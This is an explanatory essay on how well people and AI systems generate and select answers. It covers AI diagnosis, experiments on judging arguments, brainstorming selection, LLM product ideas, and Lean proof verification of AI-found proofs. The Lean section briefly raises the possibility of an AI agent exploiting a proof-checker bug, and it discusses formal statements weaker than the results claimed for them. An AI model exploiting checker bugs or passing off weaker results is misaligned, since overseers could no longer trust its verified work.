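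Laboratory tests can often identify the right diagnosis once it is on the list. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) followed an AI system through 546 cases with 12 possible diseases and a "none of these" option. Evidence from the work-up changed its leading diagnosis from wrong to right in 22.7% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.7%. For one patient with multiple sclerosis and a severe headache, the system initially gave bleeding around the brain a 79% probability. It switched to "none of these" after a normal head scan, then to meningitis, the correct diagnosis, after a spinal fluid test. The system used its "none of these" option, whereas people neglect the equivalent branch in fault trees, but it had only 12 named diseases to track.

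Another model can also propose the correct diagnosis when the first one misses it. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a system called Doctorina got its first choice wrong in 27 of 150 primary-care cases. In 19 of those, at least one of four general language models had it right. All five systems were wrong in the other eight, so the correct diagnosis was among their first choices in 95% of the 150 cases. Someone would still have to choose among them, and in nine cases only one of the five was right, so a majority vote would have rejected the correct answer.

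For known genetic diseases, a program doesn't have to propose candidate diagnoses, because it can score the patient's symptoms against a catalogue of diseases. If the catalogue is complete, finding the right disease depends on the scoring. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* reports that Exomiser, an established tool that works this way, ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of 5,213 published cases, compared with 23.6% for the best of seven language models.

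Generating the right diagnosis matters most for patients whom many doctors have already failed to diagnose. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* describes 90 such patients, who had typically been ill for more than seven years before their evaluation ended. Two language models proposed the eventual diagnosis for 13% and 10% of them, and a clinical review had found it for 6%. One of the models took five seconds per case and cost three cents. In a later version of their study, Buckley and colleagues gave summaries of other patients from the same network to a diagnostic system built on the newer GPT-5.4. The system named the disease or the gene for 13 of the 26 patients whom the network had diagnosed through its own evaluation.

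## Arguments: how people judge their own reasons and other people's

People are often too lenient with their own arguments, like doctors who stop looking once a diagnosis seems to fit. They offer the first reason that makes some sense and stop there, yet many of them quickly spot the flaws in other people's reasons. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber built a theory on this difference. If they are right, people can evaluate arguments fairly well but seldom apply that skill to their own, so how well an argument is evaluated depends heavily on who judges it.

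### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and for deciding whether to let them persuade us, not for improving a person's own beliefs and decisions, as philosophers have traditionally assumed. By reasoning they mean only the conscious handling of reasons, not the inferences people make without noticing, such as judging a stranger's character from his face. Humans depend on what others tell them, but others sometimes lie. A listener who believes only the people he trusts is safe but misses much that is true. A speaker he doesn't trust can still persuade him by giving reasons that the listener can check for himself.

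The theory predicts that people will mostly produce arguments for their own side, a tendency called *myside bias* or confirmation bias, and that they won't work hard on them. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, imagines a couple choosing between two apartments. Martin wants the one in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute. Sarah might reply that hers would get longer, or that it would take her through a bad part of town. Preparing for every possible objection would take Martin more effort than waiting to hear which one she raises. Listeners should be demanding, so that poor arguments don't mislead them, and objective enough to accept a strong argument for a conclusion they dislike. Good selection then comes from people evaluating each other's arguments.

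Some older findings fit this. In 1991 the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that people who defended a view on questions such as why children fail at school rarely anticipated objections. But when she and her colleagues showed mock jurors a verdict that differed from their own, nearly all could argue against it. These findings involve different arguments in different settings, so a cleaner test would have people judge the same argument twice, once as their own and once as a stranger's.

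### Judging one's own argument in disguise

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, used *choice blindness*, people's frequent failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. In an earlier study, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions, and many participants then defended the opposite of what they had said.

In the first experiment, 237 online participants each worked through five logic problems. They chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reason. In an example from NHPR's *The Selective Laziness Of Human Reasoning* (2016), a shop sells apples among other things, and none of its apples are organic. It follows that some of the shop's fruits are not organic, but it doesn't follow that none of them are.

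The participants then saw all five problems again. Each time, the researchers reminded them of their earlier answer, showed them a different answer with an argument, supposedly from another participant, and let them change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers attributed to each participant an answer he had not given, and presented his real answer and argument as somebody else's. Participants who had been wrong were told they had given the right answer, and those who had been right were told they had given the most common wrong one.

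A second experiment with 174 people added an opening stage in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer before justifying it. The results below cover only participants who said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the swap.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% | 43% |
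| Right before judging the argument | 41% | 43% |
| Right afterwards | 62% | 64% |

Much of the 21-percentage-point gain in accuracy came from the researchers supplying a better candidate answer. Everyone who had been wrong was now shown the right answer, labelled as their own. Participants who simply kept whatever answer the researchers attributed to them would have been right 59% of the time in the first experiment and 57% in the second.

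A fairer measure is the share of accepted arguments that supported valid answers. When participants judged their own arguments believing they were someone else's, this share was 54% and 58% in the two experiments, compared with 41% and 43% of all the arguments they had written. In the second experiment, they accepted 57% of their valid arguments (true accepts) and 31% of their invalid ones (false accepts), a ratio of about 1.9. When the same people had justified their quick answers earlier, they kept 76% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, so that review did nothing to favor right answers. The two stages aren't perfectly comparable, because participants hadn't seen a rival answer next to their own in the earlier one. Still, they went from being unable to filter out their own wrong answers to being weakly selective when they thought they were judging someone else.

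### The half who noticed

In the first experiment 53% of participants said they had noticed the swap, and in the second 46% did. Trouche and colleagues cautiously excluded all of them, even though most couldn't say which problem had the swap. This removed a larger share of the people who had answered correctly. In the first experiment, 64% of them noticed, against 41% of those who had answered wrongly. Neuroskeptic (2015), in a blog post also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that the people who remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

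People choosing carelessly between two answers would reject their own argument about half the time, so rejection rates of 56% and 58% are poor evidence that people judged strictly. But carelessness doesn't explain why they rejected invalid arguments much more often than valid ones, since careless people would reject both equally often.

Excluding participants who noticed that the argument was their own may also have raised the rejection rate, because people who find their own reason convincing are probably more likely to recognise it. If everyone who noticed would otherwise have accepted their argument, the rejection rate among all participants would be 26% in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The experiments therefore support the claim that many people reject their own reasons when these seem to come from a stranger, but not that most people would.

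### Whether arguments or confidence change minds

If exchanging arguments selects the good ones, people should respond to an argument's quality and not just to the confidence of the person presenting it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this by removing the speaker and giving 42 students in Paris short trick questions, followed by a printed argument from an earlier participant. Students changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases when they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, but in none of 35 cases when they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

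Participants in a larger experiment read that Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick, and that Paul is married and Patrick is not. They then had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that one can't tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. Only 19 of the 215 participants answered yes with a correct justification. After reading one argument for the correct answer, 39% of those who had said one can't tell changed their minds, and almost all of these could then explain why. The more confident half changed their minds slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%), although the difference could be due to chance.

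The two acceptance rates come from different people, and those who resisted the wrong argument had already understood the puzzle, so the rates are weak evidence that people evaluate arguments almost perfectly. In a more informative follow-up, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, so that "can't tell" became correct and the old argument for "yes" no longer worked. That argument had persuaded 42% of the people who were wrong about the original puzzle, but it now persuaded only one person in 26. So people were responding to the argument's logic and not just its wording, though the mismatch between the argument and the new question was fairly easy to spot.

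### Groups and Wason's cards

The best-known evidence on group discussion comes from a card puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. People must decide which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 70–80% of their participants solved the puzzle when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10–20% when they worked alone. Some groups found the answer even though no member had it beforehand.

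Mercier and Sperber argue that the others didn't simply defer to whoever seemed cleverest, because in transcripts most people give way only after somebody has convinced them that they were wrong. General intelligence also correlates at only 0.33 with success on this task, so following the cleverest person wouldn't work very well. They also argue against the suggestion that company makes people try harder, because groups usually make poorer use of their members' abilities than they could, and paying people rarely improves their reasoning.

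However, people can apparently also learn from other people's candidate answers without hearing arguments for them. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced conversation with competitive auctions, and participants learned to solve Wason's task as well as they did in ordinary groups. They attribute this to the pooling of information and feedback from payoffs.

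Trouche and colleagues also had 98 Swiss students and 151 French ten-year-olds solve puzzles alone and then in groups of three to five. Their results make it possible to separate generation from selection. In the table, coverage is the share of groups in which at least one member had the right answer before discussion.

| Puzzle | Individuals right | Coverage | Groups right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
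| Married or unmarried (students) | 22% | 50% | 64% |
| Birds circling a mountain (children) | 7% | 26% | 30% |
| Books on a shelf (children) | 13% | 39% | 61% |
| Stamp collector (children) | 25% | 68% | 58% |

On the first three puzzles, the groups exceeded their coverage, which they couldn't have done just by picking from their members' first answers. Discussion was therefore producing new candidates as well as selecting among old ones. The student groups always adopted the right answer when a member had it, even if that member wasn't the most confident. This excludes one group whose members rejected the standard answer on the grounds that a widower, for instance, may be neither married nor unmarried.

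### Where discussion fails

The result was different for a puzzle about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people answer €10 because they think he loses €10 by buying the stamp back. Five of the 13 groups that started with the right answer gave it up, and groups often adopted the most confident child's answer. Trouche and colleagues suspect that children who had done the sums correctly couldn't persuade their group because they couldn't explain what was wrong with the tempting answer.

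Groups also do badly when no member has the necessary concepts. In one study, 13-year-olds discussed a physics problem that depended on the difference between the speed of a point and the speed of rotation, and gave more wrong answers afterwards than before. When everyone agrees from the start, people add arguments for the shared view without examining them, and may become more extreme. Moshman himself later wrote that groups can be less rational than their members, depending on their size, their circumstances, and whether people respect reasons and one another.

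Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, tested whether discussion helps people reason about a subject they care about. Argentine students judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises, first alone and then in groups. Accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on neutral subjects and from 67% to 77% on abortion. But when only one member had been right alone, the group usually sided with the majority, and it reached the right answer just 27% of the time on neutral subjects and in seven of 17 cases on abortion. Because there were only two possible answers, some of those lone members may have been right by luck and had no convincing argument to offer the others.

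Partisanship, the obvious explanation for the abortion results, doesn't fit all of them. On invalid arguments for conclusions the students disagreed with, accuracy fell from 77% to 65% in groups. The groups had become more willing to call these arguments valid, whereas partisans would have become less willing.

### Rejecting what one doesn't want to hear

The theory's critics can also say that people are strict with other people's arguments because they dislike the conclusions. Messages in favour of flu vaccination, for example, change few minds and sometimes harden the opposition. Mercier answers that people evaluate such messages fairly and then think of counterarguments, which a leaflet can't address. Talking with experts does increase support for vaccination. But an observer can't easily tell a fair evaluation followed by a rejection from a biased evaluation, and Mercier lists as an open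 question whether prior beliefs bias the evaluation itself.

The swap experiment has a related difficulty, because participants believed that the argument contradicted their own answer. People generally give their own opinions more weight than other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, regard this as sensible caution towards people whose interests may differ from one's own. Some participants may therefore have rejected an argument to defend an answer they mistakenly thought was theirs. This alone would not have made them harder on invalid arguments than on valid ones, but it could help explain why they rejected more than 40% of the valid ones.

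Other scholars dispute what reasoning is for. Some accept that it began as argument but think people have since adapted it to planning and solitary reflection. Others hold that its purpose was always to gain knowledge, which people do best together. Both views are compatible with experiments showing that discussion often helps, so choosing between them matters little for improving selection.

### An evaluator no better than the generator

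In the swap experiment, each person evaluated their own argument a few minutes after producing it, so the evaluator cannot have been more able than the generator. The difference was that the person no longer felt responsible for the argument and had another answer to compare it with. An equally able colleague has both advantages, and may also have different candidate answers.

In the second experiment, one such evaluator raised the share of valid arguments from 43% to 58%. Adding a second whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would raise it to about 72%, but the two together would accept only a third of the valid arguments. The real gain would probably be smaller, because equally able people often share a wrong intuition, as the children did about the stamp.

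People of equal ability are much better at judging a right answer when it comes with a demonstration they can follow. Only 9% of participants solved the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick on their own, but 37% of those who gave the usual wrong answer could justify the right one after reading a few lines from someone no more expert than they were.

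## Brainstorming: whether people pick the best of their ideas

Whoever chooses among ideas for a new product or a better university course has to guess how well they would work, because the person proposing an idea usually can't show that it is right, as someone who has solved a logic puzzle can. The best-known method for producing such ideas is *brainstorming*, which the American advertising executive Alex Osborn described in a 1953 book. He gave four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, don't criticise any of them, welcome strange ones, and combine and improve on earlier ones. People choose among the ideas only afterwards.

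Osborn called it "almost axiomatic that quantity breeds quality in ideation". This can mean that a longer list contains more good ideas, or that people with a longer list choose better ones. A company that brainstorms needs both to be true, because it will carry out only a few of the ideas.

### Longer lists

Psychologists who study brainstorming usually count an idea as good if trained raters find it both original and feasible. By this measure, longer lists contain more good ideas. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) cites a 1987 study by Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe in which the number of ideas and the number of good ideas correlated at 0.82. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.69. These figures are consistent with Simonton's equal-odds rule, under which the proportion of good ideas stays constant as the number of ideas grows.

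But Osborn was wrong to predict that people would have twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers test this by comparing a group that talks with the same number of people working separately, whose lists they merge after removing duplicates. Diehl and Stroebe, like many others, found that people working separately produced more ideas and more good ones. The difference is often twofold. The main reason seems to be that group members have to take turns speaking, and while they wait they forget the ideas they meant to mention and can't think of new ones.

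Many psychologists therefore advised companies against brainstorming in groups. This advice assumed that the extra good ideas would survive the choice that follows.

### Choosing about as well as chance

Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Stroebe tested that assumption in *Productivity is not enough* (2006). Students in Amsterdam, in groups of three, suggested ways to improve teaching in their psychology department, either talking together or working in separate rooms. They then picked and ranked their four best ideas. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility, and ideas above average on both counted as good. The table gives the averages for 42 groups. The favourites are each talking group's top three ideas, or the top idea from each of three people working separately.

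| | Working separately | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 57 | 27 |
| Good ideas per group | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of the favourites | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of the favourites | 3.85 | 3.77 |

People working separately had three times as many good ideas as people working together, but their favourites were no better. In both cases the favourites scored about the same as the average idea on the list, so the students could have done as well by choosing at random. The number of good ideas a group produced barely correlated with the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of the ones it chose. The students were still satisfied with their choices, especially those who had worked together.

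The comparison between the two arrangements is a weaker test than it looks, because nobody saw the merged list of 57 ideas. Students in separate rooms chose only from their own lists of about 20 each, while a talking group chose from 27. In two other experiments, groups chose together from merged lists. Putman and Paulus (2003) found that groups with longer lists chose more original ideas, but Faure (2004) found that they chose no better. It therefore remains unclear whether a longer list helps. The stronger finding is that the students' favourites were hardly better than a random sample of their own ideas.

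The experiment also bears on Osborn's first claim. Half of the groups received instructions to produce and choose ideas as a single task. Among people working separately, this raised output from 46 ideas per group to 68, partly because they spent longer on it. The share of good ideas stayed at about 23%, which is consistent with a constant hit rate.

### Feasible before original

Rietzschel suspected that students were overlooking good ideas on their own lists. In a further experiment, before students made their final choice, he asked some to cross out every idea not worth considering and others to mark the ideas worth considering. Crossing out left a longer shortlist (10 ideas against 6) but didn't lead to better choices. Telling students that a good idea is both original and feasible didn't help either. But the experiment had only 55 students across six conditions, so it could have missed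 a moderate effect.

He then gave 85 students the same list of 50 ideas and asked each to choose four. The ideas averaged 2.18 out of 5 for originality. Students asked for the "best" ideas chose ones that averaged 1.96, lower than expected from a random draw. Students asked for the "most creative" ideas chose ones that averaged 2.78. Half of the students in each group first rated all 50 ideas for originality, feasibility and desirability, but this did not make their choices significantly more original.

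The students could evidently find original ideas when asked for them, but when they chose the best ideas, they mostly looked for feasible ones that they wanted to see carried out. The request for creative ideas raised originality by 0.8 points and lowered feasibility by only 0.2, but the students who received it were less satisfied with their choices. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe report in a 2010 article on the same interventions that the request also lowered the rated effectiveness of the chosen ideas. It made the students favour a different quality, and it is not clear that it made them better judges overall.

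A preference for safe ideas can also stop people from choosing more creative ideas when they have produced them. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2014), in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, found that people produced more creative ideas when the problem was narrower, but did not choose more creative ones. Instructions that emphasised creativity made both the ideas people produced and the ideas they chose more creative.

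### The best five and the chosen five

Originality matters less to a company than whether anyone will buy the product. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, therefore asked potential customers whether they would buy the products proposed. They had 44 students from a product design course invent sports or household products for other students. Each student worked in groups of four in two half-hour sessions. In one session the group worked together throughout, and in the other its members worked alone for the first ten minutes. Each group then had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas.

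The students produced 443 ideas. Each idea got about 20 ratings from business students, who judged its commercial value, and more than 40 from other students, who rated how likely they were to buy it. Groups whose members started alone produced 28 ideas on average, and groups that worked together throughout produced 12. The table compares the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, of all ideas, the five highest-rated ideas and the five ideas the group chose.

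| | All ideas | Five rated highest | Five the group chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone first, business value | 4.79 | 6.03 | 4.63 |
| Alone first, purchase intent | 4.93 | 6.20 | 4.95 |
| Together throughout, business value | 4.52 | 5.18 | 4.77 |
| Together throughout, purchase intent | 4.58 | 5.30 | 4.63 |

The columns come from separate statistical models, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little. Groups whose members started alone chose five ideas that were about average, even though they had much better ones available. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used the same ratings to find the top five and to score them, and some ideas reach the top by luck. With this many ratings per idea, though, luck probably explains less than half of the gap.

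When group members started alone, the correlation between the group's own ranking and the judges' was only 0.16 for business value and 0.18 for purchase intent. When they worked together throughout, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.10, too low to distinguish from zero. Individuals' rankings before any discussion were more accurate than those of either type of group. Discussion may have made their judgment worse, although it usually helps people solve logic puzzles.

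With evaluators this weak, the length of the list matters less than the evaluators' accuracy or the average quality of the ideas. At a correlation of 0.16, the graded selection model implies that doubling the list from 28 ideas to 56 would improve the expected top choice by only about 0.04 standard deviations, while doubling the correlation would improve it by about 0.3. Raising the average quality of the ideas also helps. Starting alone raised average purchase intent by 0.35 points, and the chosen ideas kept 0.32 points of that gain, but none of the gain in business value.

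### Creators and managers

In many companies, some people come up with ideas and others choose among them. Berg (2016) compared the two roles in the circus industry, where performers create new acts and managers decide which ones go into a show. He collected more than 150 videos of acts and asked 339 professionals to watch ten each and predict how much audiences would like them, share them and support them with money. More than 13,000 members of the public then watched the videos.

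Creators overestimated how well their own circus acts would do, but predicted the success of other creators' acts better than managers did. This resembles the finding that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. According to Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn't a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016), managers did no better than observers with no circus background. The managers' main mistake was undervaluing unusual acts, some of which became the audience's favourites.

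Most of the managers had once been creators themselves, so a lack of talent or experience is an unlikely explanation. Berg suspects that coming up with ideas keeps people open to unfamiliar ones, while applying standards makes them rely on what worked before. He tested this in a laboratory experiment, described by Lee (2016), in which he assigned the roles at random. Some participants invented products and others wrote criteria for judging them, and then everyone ranked four other products. The inventors more often ranked the most successful one first.

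However, Berg had chosen a set in which the most successful product was also highly novel. So anything that made people favour novelty would have looked like better judgment, even if it would have misled them about a set in which the novel product failed. The circus study is more convincing on this point because some of its unusual acts did badly.

Other research suggests that people undervalue novelty when they are unsure. *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2011 study by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues in which people said they liked creativity but had trouble recognising a creative idea when they were uncertain.

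### Choosing by intuition

Quick choices might be better if careful thought draws attention to everything that could go wrong with an unusual idea. Wronska (2020), in *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this*, describes two experiments by Yuxi Zhu and colleagues. Participants saw 18 ideas for getting more people to travel by train and chose the six they thought were most creative. Experts had already rated the ideas. Half the participants followed their intuition and half analysed the ideas carefully.

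The intuitive group chose ideas more creative and original than the average on the list, while the analytical group did no better than chance on either measure. Both groups chose ideas more useful than average. The study had no group that chose without special instructions, so Wronska points out that the difference may arise because analysis hurts rather than because intuition helps. The participants had also been told to look for creative ideas, an instruction that had already made Rietzschel's students choose more original ones.

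Ritter and two colleagues (2012) tested distraction instead. People who did something else before listing their ideas came up with ideas that were about as creative as those of people who had thought about the problem first, but they were better at picking their most creative one. In both lines of research, experts or other raters decided which ideas were creative, so neither shows that intuition finds the ideas that succeed in practice.

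### Ideas written by AI

A brainstorming session in a company costs tens to hundreds of dollars per idea, including meeting time, travel and overheads. A language model produces another idea for almost nothing. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies of people using language models to develop ideas. All 61 included a stage for producing ideas, and in 46 of them the model alone supplied the ideas.

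*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas that students wrote in 2021 with 200 that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. All were for products that students could buy for $50 or less. About 20 potential customers rated each idea without knowing where it came from. Average purchase intent was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's, and 49% for those GPT-4 wrote after seeing a few successful examples. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas.

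These results suggest that a company could benefit from AI ideas without choosing well among them, because a random pick from GPT-4's list would, on average, have had a higher purchase intent than a random pick from the students' list. Better writing doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since customers rated the students' ideas about the same as before when GPT-4 reworded them in its own style.

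The model's ideas resembled one another more than the students' did, so each additional one explored less new ground. Newer models, varied instructions and generating more ideas all reduced this problem. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, they found steadily closer matches for the students' ideas, although some student ideas remained far from anything the model proposed. They advise managers to generate many ideas and select from them. But the customers in their study only scored ideas and never had to choose one, and they leave the question of how well AI could choose to future research.

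### Whose idea of good

Most of these experiments define a good idea as one that raters scored highly, so people may seem to choose badly when they want something other than what the raters were looking for. *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* (2024) found that researchers also disagree on how to measure good selection.

This objection explains much of the result from Amsterdam. When students rated the list of 50 ideas, their average ratings agreed closely with the trained raters' (0.87 for originality and 0.82 for feasibility). So they could tell which ideas were original but preferred others. In the 2006 experiment, the rater gave high marks for originality to a proposal to improve students' concentration with hypnosis, and low marks to a proposal to teach in smaller groups. A student who chose smaller groups might still have been good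 at recognising a useful reform.

The results for new products are harder to explain this way, because the inventors were students trying to design things that other students would buy. But customers also disagree with one another. When Terwiesch and colleagues had the students' ideas reworded, customers' average ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at only 0.53, with about 20 people rating each idea. If customers' opinions vary independently, this implies that one customer's opinion would correlate with such an average at only about 0.17, which is close to the accuracy of the groups that started alone in the 2010 experiment. This suggests that those groups predicted demand about as well as a single customer would have, although the products and rating scales differed, so the match may be a coincidence.

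Averaging many people's opinions predicts what customers want more accurately, but it makes evaluation the labor-intensive step. Customers in the 2026 study rated about 40 ideas each. At that rate, getting 20 ratings for each of 1,000 AI ideas would take 500 people. Even then, the ratings would be only predictions of sales, just as experts' ratings of AI-written research ideas are only predictions of how the research will turn out.

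## Mathematics: proofs and constructions that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas the quality of a product idea depends on what people want. Mathematicians have traditionally judged proofs by reading them, which works badly when a proof is very long. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and then said they were 99% sure it was correct. In 2003 Hales announced a project to have a computer check every step, which he finished in 2014.

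In November 2026, mathematicians ran the same kind of check on a much longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day. Mathematics now has an evaluator that is fast and almost never wrong, so its main limits must lie elsewhere.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, like "whole number" or "list of names" in other programming languages, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by confirming that the object has the right type, much as other languages check types to reject a program that multiplies a name by a number.

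A small program, the *kernel*, makes this final check. People and AI systems write proofs in shorthand, and a much larger part of Lean expands the shorthand into elementary steps. Mistakes in the larger part do no harm as long as the kernel catches them. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe this design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how many attempts it took.

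An author can still leave a gap by writing the keyword "sorry" in place of an argument, or assume something as a new axiom. Lean can expose both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. Most proofs need at most three standard axioms.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers occur. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this conjecture that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean.

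Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier setting. His proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. They spent about six weeks on the problem. Claude had failed 650 times in an earlier attempt, according to Xataka, though Anthropic says that attempt led to a smaller new result.

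*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

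Andrew Sutherland of MIT timed some of these checks and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the fastest checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, while another took about 28 minutes on 80. That is roughly 3.5 and 37 hours of work for a single thread, and renting that much computing time would cost a few dollars. Compiling so much code beforehand needs a large computer. When Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London, tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 cores (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

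Finding a proof can cost much more. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the reported cost as $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel.

In the accept-or-reject model, a false-accept rate near zero puts the precision ceiling near 100%. If the checker also accepts every valid proof, the success rate equals coverage and there is no selection gap. A generator with a higher hit rate could have saved Alpöge weeks, whereas a checker ten times faster would have saved him very little time.

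### When a checker is wrong

Even a tiny false-accept rate matters for hard theorems, because valid proofs are so rare. A bug in a proof checker can also do more damage than a human referee's occasional mistake. If the bug lets someone prove a contradiction, they can use it to prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in its kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted it because of a different bug that nanoda's developers had since fixed. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*,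 reports that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after someone reduced the false proof to a short contradiction and reported it.

One response was to prove that a checker is sound. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker for Lean, together with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. But de Moura warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still contain bugs. His team therefore added con-ron, a version in another language that is very unlikely to be affected by the same bug.

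An AI helped write both the Riemann proof and con-leche, the fastest of the checkers that accepted it. The certificate doesn't depend on con-leche alone, because people had independently written other checkers. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

Checking could become slow again as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one collection of code with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, which current independent checkers cannot handle. In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result on fluid equations because its Lean verification hadn't finished, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

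### Whether the statement says what was meant

Even a perfect checker would confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that this statement is the one they meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

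No correct checker would accept a proof of that statement, so an author who tried to prove it would eventually notice that something was wrong. Statements that are true but weaker than intended are more dangerous, because they can have valid proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Among 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only that the paper came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

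The physicist Peter Woit makes a similar complaint in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. OpenAI had described one of its results as proving the existence part of a million-dollar prize problem in physics. Woit found that the Lean code proves existence only in a weak sense, which doesn't satisfy the official description of the problem unless the solver also proves further properties.

Some statements are very long. The company Axiom used about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all those lines carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false, but a proof gives less protection against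 an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

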